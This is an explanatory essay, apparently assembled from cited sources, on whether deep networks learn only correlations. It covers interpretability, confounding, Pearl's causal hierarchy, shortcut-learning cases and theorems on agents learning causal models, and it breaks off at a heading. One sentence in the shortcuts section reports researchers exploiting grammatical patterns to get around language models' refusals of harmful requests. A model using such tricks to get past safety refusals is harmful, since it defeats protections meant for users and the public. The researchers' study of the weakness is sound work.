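# Do deep networks learn only correlations? Black boxes, causes and unrewarded simplicity

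## What are correlation, causation and a black box?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image recognisers and speech transcribers. It uses deep networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Critics have long complained that nobody can follow how these networks arrive at their outputs, and that the networks learn correlations in their data without learning what causes what. In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) listed both complaints among ten concerns about the method.

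### Layers, weights and loss

A deep network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. For a photograph, the input numbers are the brightnesses of the pixels; for a text, they stand for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its own set of weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative total into zero. If *a* is the list of values in one layer, the values in the next are σ(*Wa* + *b*), where *W* and *b* hold the adjustable numbers and σ is the nonlinear function. Without σ, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. The 2012 image-recognition network that started the current boom had eight layers of adjustable weights and 60 million adjustable numbers,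 and its builders trained it on roughly a million pictures.

Training starts with random weights and uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. For example, a language model is trained to predict the next token of a text. Given "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Back-propagation then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This cycle repeats over a vast number of examples. In this basic form, the loss only compares outputs with data and has no term for causes, theories or simplicity.

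For any given input, each layer takes on a pattern of values, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the representation changes with each input. Some parts of it are easy to interpret. For example, units in image networks may respond to horizontal lines or to wheels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses "representation" only for the raw values after a change of coordinates that may make their structure easier to see, but common usage covers the raw values too.

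### A box with nothing hidden in it

Engineers call a system a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand how it turns one into the other. The term is a little odd for a deep network, because anyone who has the file can read every weight and record the value of every unit. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) starts from this oddity. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students follow those lines without trouble. After training, researchers have a complete description of the network but cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights.

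Networks are hard to understand partly because their units have no descriptive labels. Marcus points out that a programmer gives a variable a name such as "last_character_typed", whereas a unit in a network is identified only as a particular node in a particular layer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows a colleague's phrase to describe the same problem, saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Engineers choose the conditions of growth but don't design the mechanisms that result.

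The deeper obstacle, Lillicrap and Kording suspect, is that there may be no short account to find. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses, and anyone who learns those rules can rightly feel that they understand good play. Go has no such list. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success, and after any small set of rules the remaining ones still add a lot of information. Everyday knowledge is even harder to compress. Balloons are rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them, but none of these facts follows from another. A network that copes with such a world has to store a great deal of incompressible information, and Lillicrap and Kording argue that people have so far felt they understood only things that can be compressed.

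They present this as a conjecture and allow that someone may yet find a language in which a trained network makes sense. Researchers have made some progress since 2019. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million interpretable patterns, known as features, in one medium-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading AI developer now has a team working out what its own models are doing, and none fully understands them.

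### Height, vocabulary and age

Marcus illustrates the other complaint with the fact that taller children, on average, know more words. This is an association, a statistical dependence between two quantities, which is called a correlation in everyday language. A network can easily learn this association but, Marcus argues, will less easily represent where it comes from. Children grow taller during the same years in which they learn to talk and read, but neither change causes the other.

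Age affects both height and vocabulary. A common cause that makes two quantities vary together, as age does here, is called a confounder. Strictly, "age" is shorthand for everything that happens as a child gets older, from bone growth to conversation. *Lexical repertoire of 24 and 30-month-old children speaking Brazilian portuguese*, a small study of children in São Paulo state, found that the median child produced 283 words at 24 months and 401 at 30 months.

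A causal model sets this out as variables with a rule for how each one arises from its causes. Here there are three variables. One arrow runs from age to height and another from age to vocabulary, and no arrow joins height and vocabulary in either direction. As rules:

- height depends on age, plus other influences such as genes and diet;
- vocabulary depends on age, plus other influences such as how much adults talk to the child.

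Such a model predicts the effects of interventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains. It also determines what would have happened to the system if things had been different. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a quantity from outside, as an experimenter does, instead of waiting to see what value it takes. To work out its effect, one replaces the rule for X with the chosen value and leaves every other rule alone. Changing a child's height in this way would not change their vocabulary, because height does not appear in the rule for vocabulary.

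Some invented numbers make the difference exact. Suppose half the children in a group are four years old and half are eight. One in ten of the four-year-olds is tall, and nine in ten of the eight-year-olds. A fifth of the four-year-olds have a large vocabulary and four fifths of the eight-year-olds do, whatever their height. Among the tall children, 90 percent are eight, so the share with a large vocabulary is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Among the short ones the same sum gives 0.26. Now make every child tall by some outside means. The group is still half fours and half eights, and the share with a large vocabulary is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Make every child short and it is 0.5 again. In symbols,

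P(large vocabulary | tall) = 0.74, but P(large vocabulary | do(tall)) = 0.5.

A network trained to predict vocabulary from height alone would lower its loss by moving its predictions towards 0.74 for tall children and 0.26 for short ones. Those are the best predictions available for children from the same population, but they would be wrong for children who had been stretched.

Researchers who have measured the confounder can often remove its influence by comparing only cases in which it is the same. Oregon State University's *Confounding*, a chapter of an epidemiology textbook, gives an example with made-up figures for thirty schoolchildren. Twelve of the 13 children with longer feet read at least 100 words a minute, compared with five of the 17 with shorter feet, so the odds of reading that fast are 28.8 times as high for the children with longer feet. Within the third grade alone, the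 textbook puts the ratio at 1.0, which means no association, so most of the apparent effect of foot length came from being in a higher grade. (A recount of the ten third-graders it lists gives 1.5, but the difference means nothing in so small a group.)

### Three questions that share one word

People who ask whether a network is "causal" may be asking about any of the following:

- Does the network represent causes in the world, for instance that age lies behind both height and vocabulary?
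- Which parts of the network, or of its input, cause its output?
- Does the network answer causal questions correctly?

A network is itself a physical system with causes and effects inside it, which can be confused with causes and effects in the world. In the vocabulary predictor, raising the height input causes the predicted vocabulary to rise, even though being taller doesn't cause a child to know more words. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) makes this distinction for methods that explain predictions by altering a model's inputs, noting that the effect they measure does not, in general, indicate causation in real life.

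The distinction between correlation and causation also applies inside a network. Suppose a pattern of internal activity predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues point out that this association supports only the claim that refusal can be read from the activity. An earlier layer might cause both the pattern and the refusal, just as a child's age affects both height and vocabulary. To show that the pattern causes refusals, a researcher has to change it and see what happens to the output.

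Correct answers to causal questions are weak evidence that a language model has learned more than correlations. It may answer that smoking causes lung cancer because its training text contains that sentence many times. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *Causal Parrots* that language models succeed at causal inference through this kind of recitation.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight language models 80 questions in which the stated evidence contradicts common sense, as in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes-or-no answers matched that evidence between 35 and 53 percent of the time, which is roughly chance. Ding and Zhang also trained a probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. The probe recovered the right answer at least 96.9 percent of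 the time from the same activity that preceded the models' answers.

They then intervened on one of the models. They had found a direction in its activity that separates a causal question from the same question with cause and effect swapped. Erasing that direction removed 96 percent of the difference between the model's responses to the two versions, so the model does use it. But pushing the activity along that direction changed the accuracy of the model's answers by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing all the activity at one late layer with the activity from a matching common-sense question had more effect, correcting 57 percent of 42 wrong answers. So the model sometimes answered wrongly even though its activity contained a readable signal for the right answer that played some part in its computation.

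It is less certain how much the signal means. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their original labels were partly confounded with the format of the question, and a probe fitted to one wording averaged only 67 percent on others. They claim that the models encode a causal direction stated in a short text, which is much less than having a causal model of smoking and disease.

### Two kinds of parsimony

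Critics who want theory from a network usually want parsimony too, since a good theory covers many observations with few assumptions. A function, meaning the overall relation between inputs and outputs, is parsimonious if it has a short description. "Multiply by two" covers infinitely many pairs of numbers in three words, while a list of a million random telephone numbers has no description much shorter than the list. The measure of parsimony is description length, the number of bits needed to specify something. Its theoretical limit is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the thing.

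A network's internal organisation can also be parsimonious, meaning that the network encodes each concept once and reuses it wherever it applies. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares this to tidy software, in which each operation is defined once and the rest of the program calls on that definition. It compares the alternative to "spaghetti code", in which the programmer has pasted slightly different copies of the same logic throughout the program. The researchers compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and one from gradient descent, and found the evolved network far more orderly inside.

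A function's Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on which network computes it. Two networks can compute the same function with very different internals, just as two different programs can print the same page. A messy network may therefore compute a simple function. An orderly network may also compute a complex one, much as a dictionary lists each word once, in order, but can't be compressed to a page.

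## What does the criticism claim, and which failures support it?

Statisticians were arguing about prediction without explanation years before deep networks became popular, and one of the best-known early papers, *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), defends it. Breiman described nature as a black box. Most statisticians, 98 percent by his estimate, assumed a formula for the inside of the box, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, then estimated the weights from data and drew conclusions from those weights. The other 2 percent treated the inside as unknown and looked for any function that predicted the outputs well, such as a decision tree or a neural network.

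Breiman, who belonged to the 2 percent, warned that conclusions from an assumed formula describe the formula, and may be wrong about nature if the formula imitates nature badly. One of his examples is a study that modeled faculty salaries as a weighted sum of gender and 25 other variables, such as publications and teaching record. The weight on gender passed the usual significance test. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, and hardly anyone asked whether the data could answer the question.

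As a consultant in the 1970s, Breiman worked on using a chemical compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments, to predict whether the compound contains chlorine. He built a decision tree from 25,000 compounds and tested it on another 5,000. The tree was right 95 percent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. He still wanted to learn how nature works, but thought he could learn more from an accurate predictor than from a neat formula that fitted poorly.

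*The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) took a more extreme position. Anderson, who edited the technology magazine Wired, argued that science could work like Google, which ranked web pages by the links pointing to them without explaining why one page was better than another. "Correlation supersedes causation," he wrote. His main example was the biologist Craig Venter, who found thousands of new species by sequencing the genetic material in seawater and air. Venter knew almost nothing about most of them except a genetic sequence that matched no other.

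The essay was about big data in general and appeared four years before the boom in deep networks. It overstated its case. Anderson attributed to Peter Norvig, Google's research director, the view that scientists can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig replies that he never said this and thinks it silly. He adds that Anderson later told him, "I was going for a reaction." In a radio interview published by WNYC Studios, Anderson took back the word "obsolete", which his headline had applied to the scientific method, but he still held that correlation was enough for now and that causation and theory would follow some day.

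### The critics' case

Ten years later, critics of deep learning treated the same reliance on correlation as a defect. In Marcus's words, deep learning finds complex correlations "with no inherent representation of causality". The word "inherent" leaves open the possibility that a network could represent causes.

He adds that researchers tend to leave out what people already know. One group trained a network to predict how towers of blocks fall, and it had to approximate Newton's laws from pixels even though those laws were already well known. He also doubts that deep learning suits a changing world. He cites Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches and did well at first, then missed the peak of the 2013 season. He uses it as a warning about prediction from data, not as an example of a deep network failing. He recommends keeping deep learning as one tool among several.

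In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018), a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, makes the stronger claim that the limit is one of principle. He argues that a system that optimises some property of the observed data, with no reference to the world outside them, can learn only associations, the lowest of his three levels of causal question. Researchers had objected that deep learning is more than curve-fitting because it tries to avoid fitting the data too closely, but Pearl replies that the choice of objective makes no difference.

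He gives the example of a shop considering doubling a price. Its sales records show what customers did when the price was high before, but the price may have been high then because of a shortage or a holiday. The records alone can't show what customers would do now unless the same market conditions return. He applies the same reasoning to a machine whose surroundings change. To adjust, the machine has to identify which mechanism has changed, and it can't do that from associations alone. He still sees a use for deep networks once a causal model has shown which quantity to calculate, because they are very good at estimating such quantities from data.

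Other critics made the claim without qualification. In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, Tsimenidis (2020) calls the failure of networks to extrapolate "absolute" and expects that if anyone ever automates causal reasoning, they will not do it with neural networks. Tsimenidis also claims that "John is father to Mary" is meaningless to a network, which cannot recognize its similarity to "George is father to John". Today's chatbots can easily make that comparison.

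### Five claims in one

The criticism combines five claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

1. The training loss measures only association.
2. The network therefore learns only association.
3. It therefore fails when circumstances change.
4. It contains no theory, only a great many unconnected regularities.
5. Nobody can inspect it to check.

The claim about the loss is largely true of basic training. But it doesn't follow that the network learns only association, since anything that improves predictions lowers the loss. A network could predict the tides by storing thousands of past tide tables or by working out where the moon is, and the loss would be the same if the predictions were equally good. Pietsch (2021), in *Big Data*, even argues that the most successful big-data algorithms follow the tradition of John Stuart Mill's methods, which look for causes by comparing cases that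 differ in some circumstance. Pearl's argument concerns what any learner can establish from observations, so it doesn't depend on the loss.

A network that has learned only associations does not always fail. The rules of Go never change, so a pattern that predicted good moves last year will predict them this year. A system that has learned the causes correctly can still fail because it misreads a blurred image. Failures under changed circumstances are therefore evidence about what a network has learned, but not proof.

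The claim about theory can also be true without the others. A player who followed a table listing the best reply to every position in tic-tac-toe would never lose, but the table would contain no theory of the game. It would not be a black box either, since anyone could look up any entry.

### How to catch a shortcut

Most of the evidence that networks fail when circumstances change involves shortcuts, cues that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Ordinary testing tends to miss them. Developers usually set aside some of their examples at random for testing, as Breiman did with his 5,000 compounds, so any misleading cue in the training examples will be in the test examples too.

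Suppose a collection of photographs shows 95 percent of its cows on grass and 95 percent of its camels on sand. A network that looks only at the background will be right on 95 percent of the photographs held back from that collection. A network that looks at the animal might score the same if one animal in twenty is hard to make out. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs photographs that break the usual pairing of animal and background, such as cows on beaches and camels in meadows. The first network will get all of those wrong, while the second should do about as well as before.

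Marcus ran a clean test of this kind in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but they failed on every odd number, returning 14 when given 15, for example.

In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so "copy the last digit" and "always write 0 at the end" both fit all the training examples. People assume the rule is to copy, but these networks behaved as if they had learned to write 0. They had at most three layers, though Marcus reports that adding hidden units or layers did not help. A network needs some inductive bias to choose between rules that fit equally well, and a preference for simple rules is one suspected source of shortcuts.

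### A bridge without grass

One of the earliest real cases was in 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes while the network learned to match his steering to the camera's view, then let it take over. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts that this went well until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. He later tested the network on many images in the laboratory and found that it had been judging the road's direction by the grass at the roadside, which was missing on the bridge.

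Grass was a good cue on the roads where the network had trained, and nothing in the training penalised its use. The network had only one hidden layer, so it was not deep in today's sense. The evidence is also a retrospective account of one incident, with no measured error rate. Pomerleau's *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992) reports that his system could learn to drive in under five minutes and reached 55 miles per hour on some roads. He made it more reliable by adding artificial images of situations that rarely came up while a person was driving. These images break the link between cue and answer during training, but the engineer has to think of each situation first.

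### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, recalls that a system that learned readable rules produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

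Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients. They tended to seek help sooner, and doctors considered them to be in great danger, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. The neural networks were the most accurate models in the study, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

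The model's prediction of low risk for asthmatics was correct under the usual care. If a hospital had used that prediction to send asthmatics home, it would have become wrong, because they would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. In the notation of interventions, P(death | asthma) was low, but P(death | asthma, do(no intensive treatment)) could have been high.

The rule came from the readable system, and Caruana says only that the neural network "probably" learned the same thing. The evidence that the network failed is therefore indirect, although the case is often described that way. No hospital used the network to decide on admissions, so it harmed nobody. The case shows that the problem isn't limited to deep networks, since a transparent learner picked up the misleading pattern from the same records.

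### Hospitals, footballers and nonsense questions

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained deep networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images, so an image's source was very useful for predicting the diagnosis. Networks could identify that source more than 99.9 percent of the time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

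The lower score still reflects real skill, so the network had also learned something about pneumonia. Performance dropped significantly in only three of the five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found the same weakness in networks for detecting COVID-19. Developers had often taken the positive and negative images from different collections. The networks relied partly on features such as text markers on the film and the position of the patient's shoulders, and they performed worse on images from other hospitals.

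With text, researchers can break the cue on purpose. Marcus describes an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested networks that answered questions about a short passage. They added a distracting sentence to each passage, such as one about a made-up quarterback in a "Champ Bowl" after a paragraph about quarterbacks in the Super Bowl. The passage still contained the correct answer, but average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent. A sentence that resembles the question usually contains the answer, but the added sentences resembled the question without answering it.

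All of these systems are now obsolete. Larger models trained on far more text have also made some of the broader criticisms from that time outdated. In 2018 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried to apply deep learning to questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, but chatbots now routinely answer such questions.

Models still learn shortcuts. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models associated certain grammatical patterns with certain subjects. A model that correctly answered a question about where Paris is could give the same answer to nonsense with the same grammatical pattern. The effect appeared in open models and in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers used such patterns to get around some refusals of harmful requests.

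Common sense can act as a cue of the same kind, since it usually leads to the right answer to a causal question. It failed in Ding and Zhang's fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models often answered wrongly there, even though a signal for the right answer could be read from their internal activity. A network that answers wrongly under changed circumstances may therefore hold the relevant information but not use it properly.

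The cases are strong evidence that a network can score well on ordinary tests while relying on a cue that later fails. They don't show that every network does this, and they are a poor guide to how common shortcuts are, because researchers went looking for these failures and published what they found.

### Could anyone have looked inside?

Opacity made some of these errors harder to find, though it caused none of them. Researchers noticed the asthma pattern because one of the competing systems happened to produce readable rules. This worries Caruana because, even if engineers could remove the asthma problem from the network, they would not know what other bad patterns it had learned that the rule-based system had not.

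*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that researchers later fitted a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate, plottable contribution from each factor, and found that chest pain and heart disease also appeared to protect pneumonia patients. The researchers believe the 1990s network had learned this too, but nobody knew at the time. They also report that the newer readable models seem to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, which would mean that hospitals need not give up accuracy to get a model they can check.

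The claim that nobody can inspect a network was too strong even in 1992, when Pomerleau made it a central claim of his thesis that neural networks "are not just black boxes". He plotted the weights into and out of individual hidden units and found one that responded to a road-shaped region on the left of the image and pushed the steering sharply left. Networks trained on highways developed detectors for lane markings instead. This worked on a very small network, and it doesn't show whether similar methods work on networks with billions of weights. Marcus was unsure how much opacity would matter in the long run. He thought it might not matter if a system is robust and self-contained, but could be crucial for anyone who has to find faults in a larger system built around it.

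### Is learning from data free of theory?

Anderson's boast and the critics' charge both assume that learning from data requires no theory. Andrews (2025) rejects this assumption in *The Immortal Science of ML*, arguing that all learning from examples needs some theory, in the broad sense of any knowledge of a subject or way of conceptualising it. However many sunrises people have seen, the observations alone do not guarantee another. Even counting them as repetitions of one event requires a concept of a sunrise. Machine learning also extends patterns from limited examples to new ones, so it must rely on assumptions that go beyond the examples.

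The no-free-lunch theorems support the same conclusion. Averaged evenly over every possible problem, no learning method generalises better than any other. A method that works well in practice must therefore have built-in assumptions that suit the problems people give it. Norvig gives the example of a coin that has come up heads 513 times in 1,000 tosses. To predict that the next toss has about an even chance of heads, one has to assume that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no effect on the coin.

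Andrews locates these assumptions in the choices researchers make about the problem, the data, the network's design, its training and its evaluation. The main example is AlphaFold 2, the system from the AI company DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its designers drew on biology and chemistry at almost every step:

- They supplied the sequences of related proteins alongside the one in question, because amino acids that tend to change together in evolution may touch each other in the folded protein.
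- They built the network around a representation of pairs of amino acids.
- They added terms to the loss that penalise chemically impossible bonds.
- They judged the results against structures that other scientists had determined by experiment.

For contrast, Andrews describes a popular way of studying gene activity in single cells. Researchers compress measurements of thousands of genes into a two-dimensional map and look for clusters, and advocates praise the method for needing little human input. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested part of the method on a known shape. The map made the shape unrecognisable and introduced false groupings. The comparison illustrates Andrews's argument but does little to prove it, because Andrews picked one famous success and one notorious failure, and the compression methods in the failure are not deep networks.

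This reply mainly addresses the claim that a network contains no theory, and answers it only in part. It shows that people use theory to build a network, but not that the trained network represents any theory of its subject. Andrews describes the learned weights as capturing statistical patterns in the training data, which is close to what the critics say. AlphaFold's bond penalties also qualify the claim about the loss, because they score the network's output against chemistry as well as data. But a rule about which bonds are possible is not a rule about what would happen under an intervention. The reply does not affect the claims about failure and inspection.

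In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini dispute even this, arguing that people can build and train a model without any knowledge of the field it is meant for, although they need such knowledge to use it in science. They disagree with Andrews partly because they define "theory" more narrowly, as the knowledge, assumptions and vocabulary of a particular science. Andrews also counts general assumptions about learning.

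AlphaFold provides some evidence for each side. Its core is a transformer, a type of network that engineers first developed to translate languages, which suggests that they can reuse much of the same machinery across fields without regard to those fields' theories. But DeepMind's team reworked it extensively for proteins, which shows that biological knowledge can help in building a model. Termine and colleagues can accept this, since they deny only that such knowledge is necessary.

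## Can a network that only observes learn about causes?

Pearl argued that a learner limited to observed data can learn only associations. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) turned this argument into a theorem, proving that observations alone do not settle causal questions. The theorem does not rule out other ways of learning about causes, and deep networks can use some of them.

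### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues match to three human activities:

- **Association** (seeing), written P(y | x). What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease?
- **Intervention** (doing), written P(y | do(x)). Will taking an aspirin cure this headache?
- **Counterfactual** (imagining), the probability that Y would have been different if X had been different, given what actually happened. The headache has gone, but would it have gone without the aspirin?

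A complete causal model is enough to answer all three kinds of question, and the answers can point in opposite directions. In one invented example, the survival rate was 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who did not. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if they gave it to nobody. The doctors had been giving the drug mainly to patients it would help. Of the patients who went without it and lived, about 90 percent would have died if they had taken it.

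That last figure is a counterfactual, and no experiment could measure it directly, because nobody can both take a drug and not take it. Suppose half the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half the untreated ones. The treatment may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it. Both possibilities would produce the same result in every trial. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, and would have lived without it in the second.

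### Two coins

Two coins are enough to show the gap between seeing and doing. Coin X lands heads (1) half the time, and coin Y matches it 90 percent of the time. Someone who records many pairs will find these proportions:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

This table could arise because X causes Y, with X landing at random and some mechanism copying the result to Y, making a mistake one time in ten. Exactly the same table would arise if Y caused X, with Y landing at random and the mechanism copying in the other direction.

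Now suppose someone sets X to heads. If X causes Y, Y copies X as usual, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9. If Y causes X, setting X overrides the copying. Y doesn't depend on X, so it is still a fair coin and the probability is 0.5. The probability is also 0.5 if X and Y both imperfectly copy a hidden third coin, which could produce the same table.

A network trained to predict Y from X does best by giving heads a probability of 0.9 when X is heads and 0.1 when X is tails, for an average loss of 0.325. This loss is the same whichever coin is the cause, because the training examples have the same distribution in every case. Training on them therefore can't favour one causal model over another, even with more tosses or more layers.

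The causal hierarchy theorem extends this to causal models in general. For every causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but gives a different answer about some intervention. There are exceptions between the second level, interventions, and the third, counterfactuals, for instance when one variable copies another without error. But a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Answering a question at one level therefore requires knowledge from that level or a higher one.

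### What else can settle the matter

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that causal inference is impossible. The theorem applies to a learner that has only observations. Anything that rules out some of the competing models can help, and an experiment does so most directly. Forcing heads a few dozen times would show whether Y follows X.

Background knowledge can also help identify causes. If coin X always lands an hour before coin Y, then Y cannot be causing X, although a hidden third coin could be influencing both. Epidemiologists use such knowledge when they compare children within a school grade. They can estimate a causal effect from records alone if they assume that grade affects both foot size and reading and that no other confounder matters.

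Observations of three or more variables sometimes contain a kind of clue about causes that two variables alone can't provide. Suppose that rain and a garden sprinkler are each associated with wet grass but not with each other. If wet grass caused them both, they would normally be associated with each other, so wet grass probably isn't the cause of both. This inference also assumes that no two influences cancel exactly.

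A network's inductive bias can supply assumptions in the same way, and a preference for simple explanations can sometimes help a learner recover hidden variables. But the assumption has to fit the world. A network with a built-in preference for "X causes Y" would be right about one pair of coins and wrong about the other, even though both pairs produce identical data.

The theorem therefore only partly supports the claim that deep networks learn only association. A network can have causal knowledge, but some of it must come from a source other than passive records of the variables in question, such as the network's own actions, assumptions its designers built in, or data from other people's experiments.

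### What an agent needs in order to adapt

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if a system keeps making good decisions under enough different changes in circumstances, it must have learned a causal model of whatever produced its data.

The coins give a simplified version of the proof. An agent bets on whether Y is heads, without seeing either coin. Someone tells the agent that they will set X to heads with probability *p*, and otherwise set Y to tails. If X causes Y, the chance that Y is heads is 0.9*p*, so a good agent bets on tails while *p* is small and switches to heads once *p* passes 0.556. An onlooker who sees where the switch happens can calculate P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) from the bets alone, as 0.5 ÷ 0.556 = 0.9. If Y causes X, the chance of heads is only 0.5*p*, so the agent never has a reason to switch.

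The theorem does this for whole networks of variables. For almost every decision problem of the kind it covers, the best decisions under all such mixtures of interventions determine the full causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's payoff, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss the weakest causal links.

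The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and with mixtures of them.
- The agent knows what has changed. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to work out the change for itself needs at least as much causal knowledge.
- The best decision depends on the circumstances. An agent that could always make the same choice would need to know nothing.
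- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, just as a diagnosis does not change the disease.

The first assumption is the most demanding, and nobody could fully check it for a real network. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. To judge their risks well without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A doctor or network that copes with only a few such changes may need to know only part of this.

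This is compatible with the hierarchy theorem, because good decisions under interventions already contain second-level information. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding an agent for adapting doesn't guarantee that it can adapt. If two causal models fit the training data equally well, the agent cannot learn which is true, and it will fail in some circumstances. For example, whatever a network trained only on the table of coin tosses predicts for do(X = 1), it will be wrong for at least one pair of coins.

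Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the model can be reconstructed from the agent's decisions. The proof doesn't look inside the agent, so a vast table listing the right bet for every possible interference would also pass, although nobody would say that the table reasons about coins. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the network has a world model in the sense of an internal representation it uses to make predictions.

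### Fewer assumptions, weaker conclusions

Researchers have since relaxed most of these assumptions. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a factory robot that moves tools and transforms products.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) changed the agent's goals instead of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, they consider an agent that can see the full state of its environment and must carry out sequences of up to *n* steps. To find the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, they offer the agent a choice between two goals: make the transition succeed at most *k* times in a series of attempts, or more than *k* times. The value of *k* at which the agent changes its preference reveals the probability,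 much as the switching point does in the coin bets. The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For a transition that happens half the time and an agent that never falls short of the best, goals of 51 steps fix the probability to within 0.1, and goals of 5,001 steps fix it to within 0.01.

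Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. The researchers show that such an agent can be perfect at every one-step goal without anyone being able to infer anything about the transition probabilities from its choices. For longer goals, trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions roughly followed the theory. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some of them.

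An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to handle new environments. Suppose the world's state consists of two quantities, X and Y, and X causes Y within each moment. To pursue any goal, the agent needs to know only how its actions change X and Y. Almost any set of probabilities for those changes would fit equally well if Y caused X, so the agent never has to find out which causes which. If somebody interfered with X directly, the agent would need to know the direction of causation.

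*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires agents to be competent only on average, rather than at every goal, and allows them to act partly at random. An agent's choices still reveal the effects of its interventions, but generally not counterfactuals, even if the agent performs perfectly, so this kind of competence shows only that an agent has reached Pearl's second level.

In all these results except part of Nayebi's, the agent can see the state of its environment or knows what has changed. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has to work out from experience which environment it is in. If two environments look the same at some point but call for different actions there, a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between them. One bit of memory might be enough for this, for example to choose between turning left and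 turning right. To contain a usable model of what each action does, the memory must also hold enough information to evaluate a rich set of further goals.

### A "causal fidelity" of 0.49

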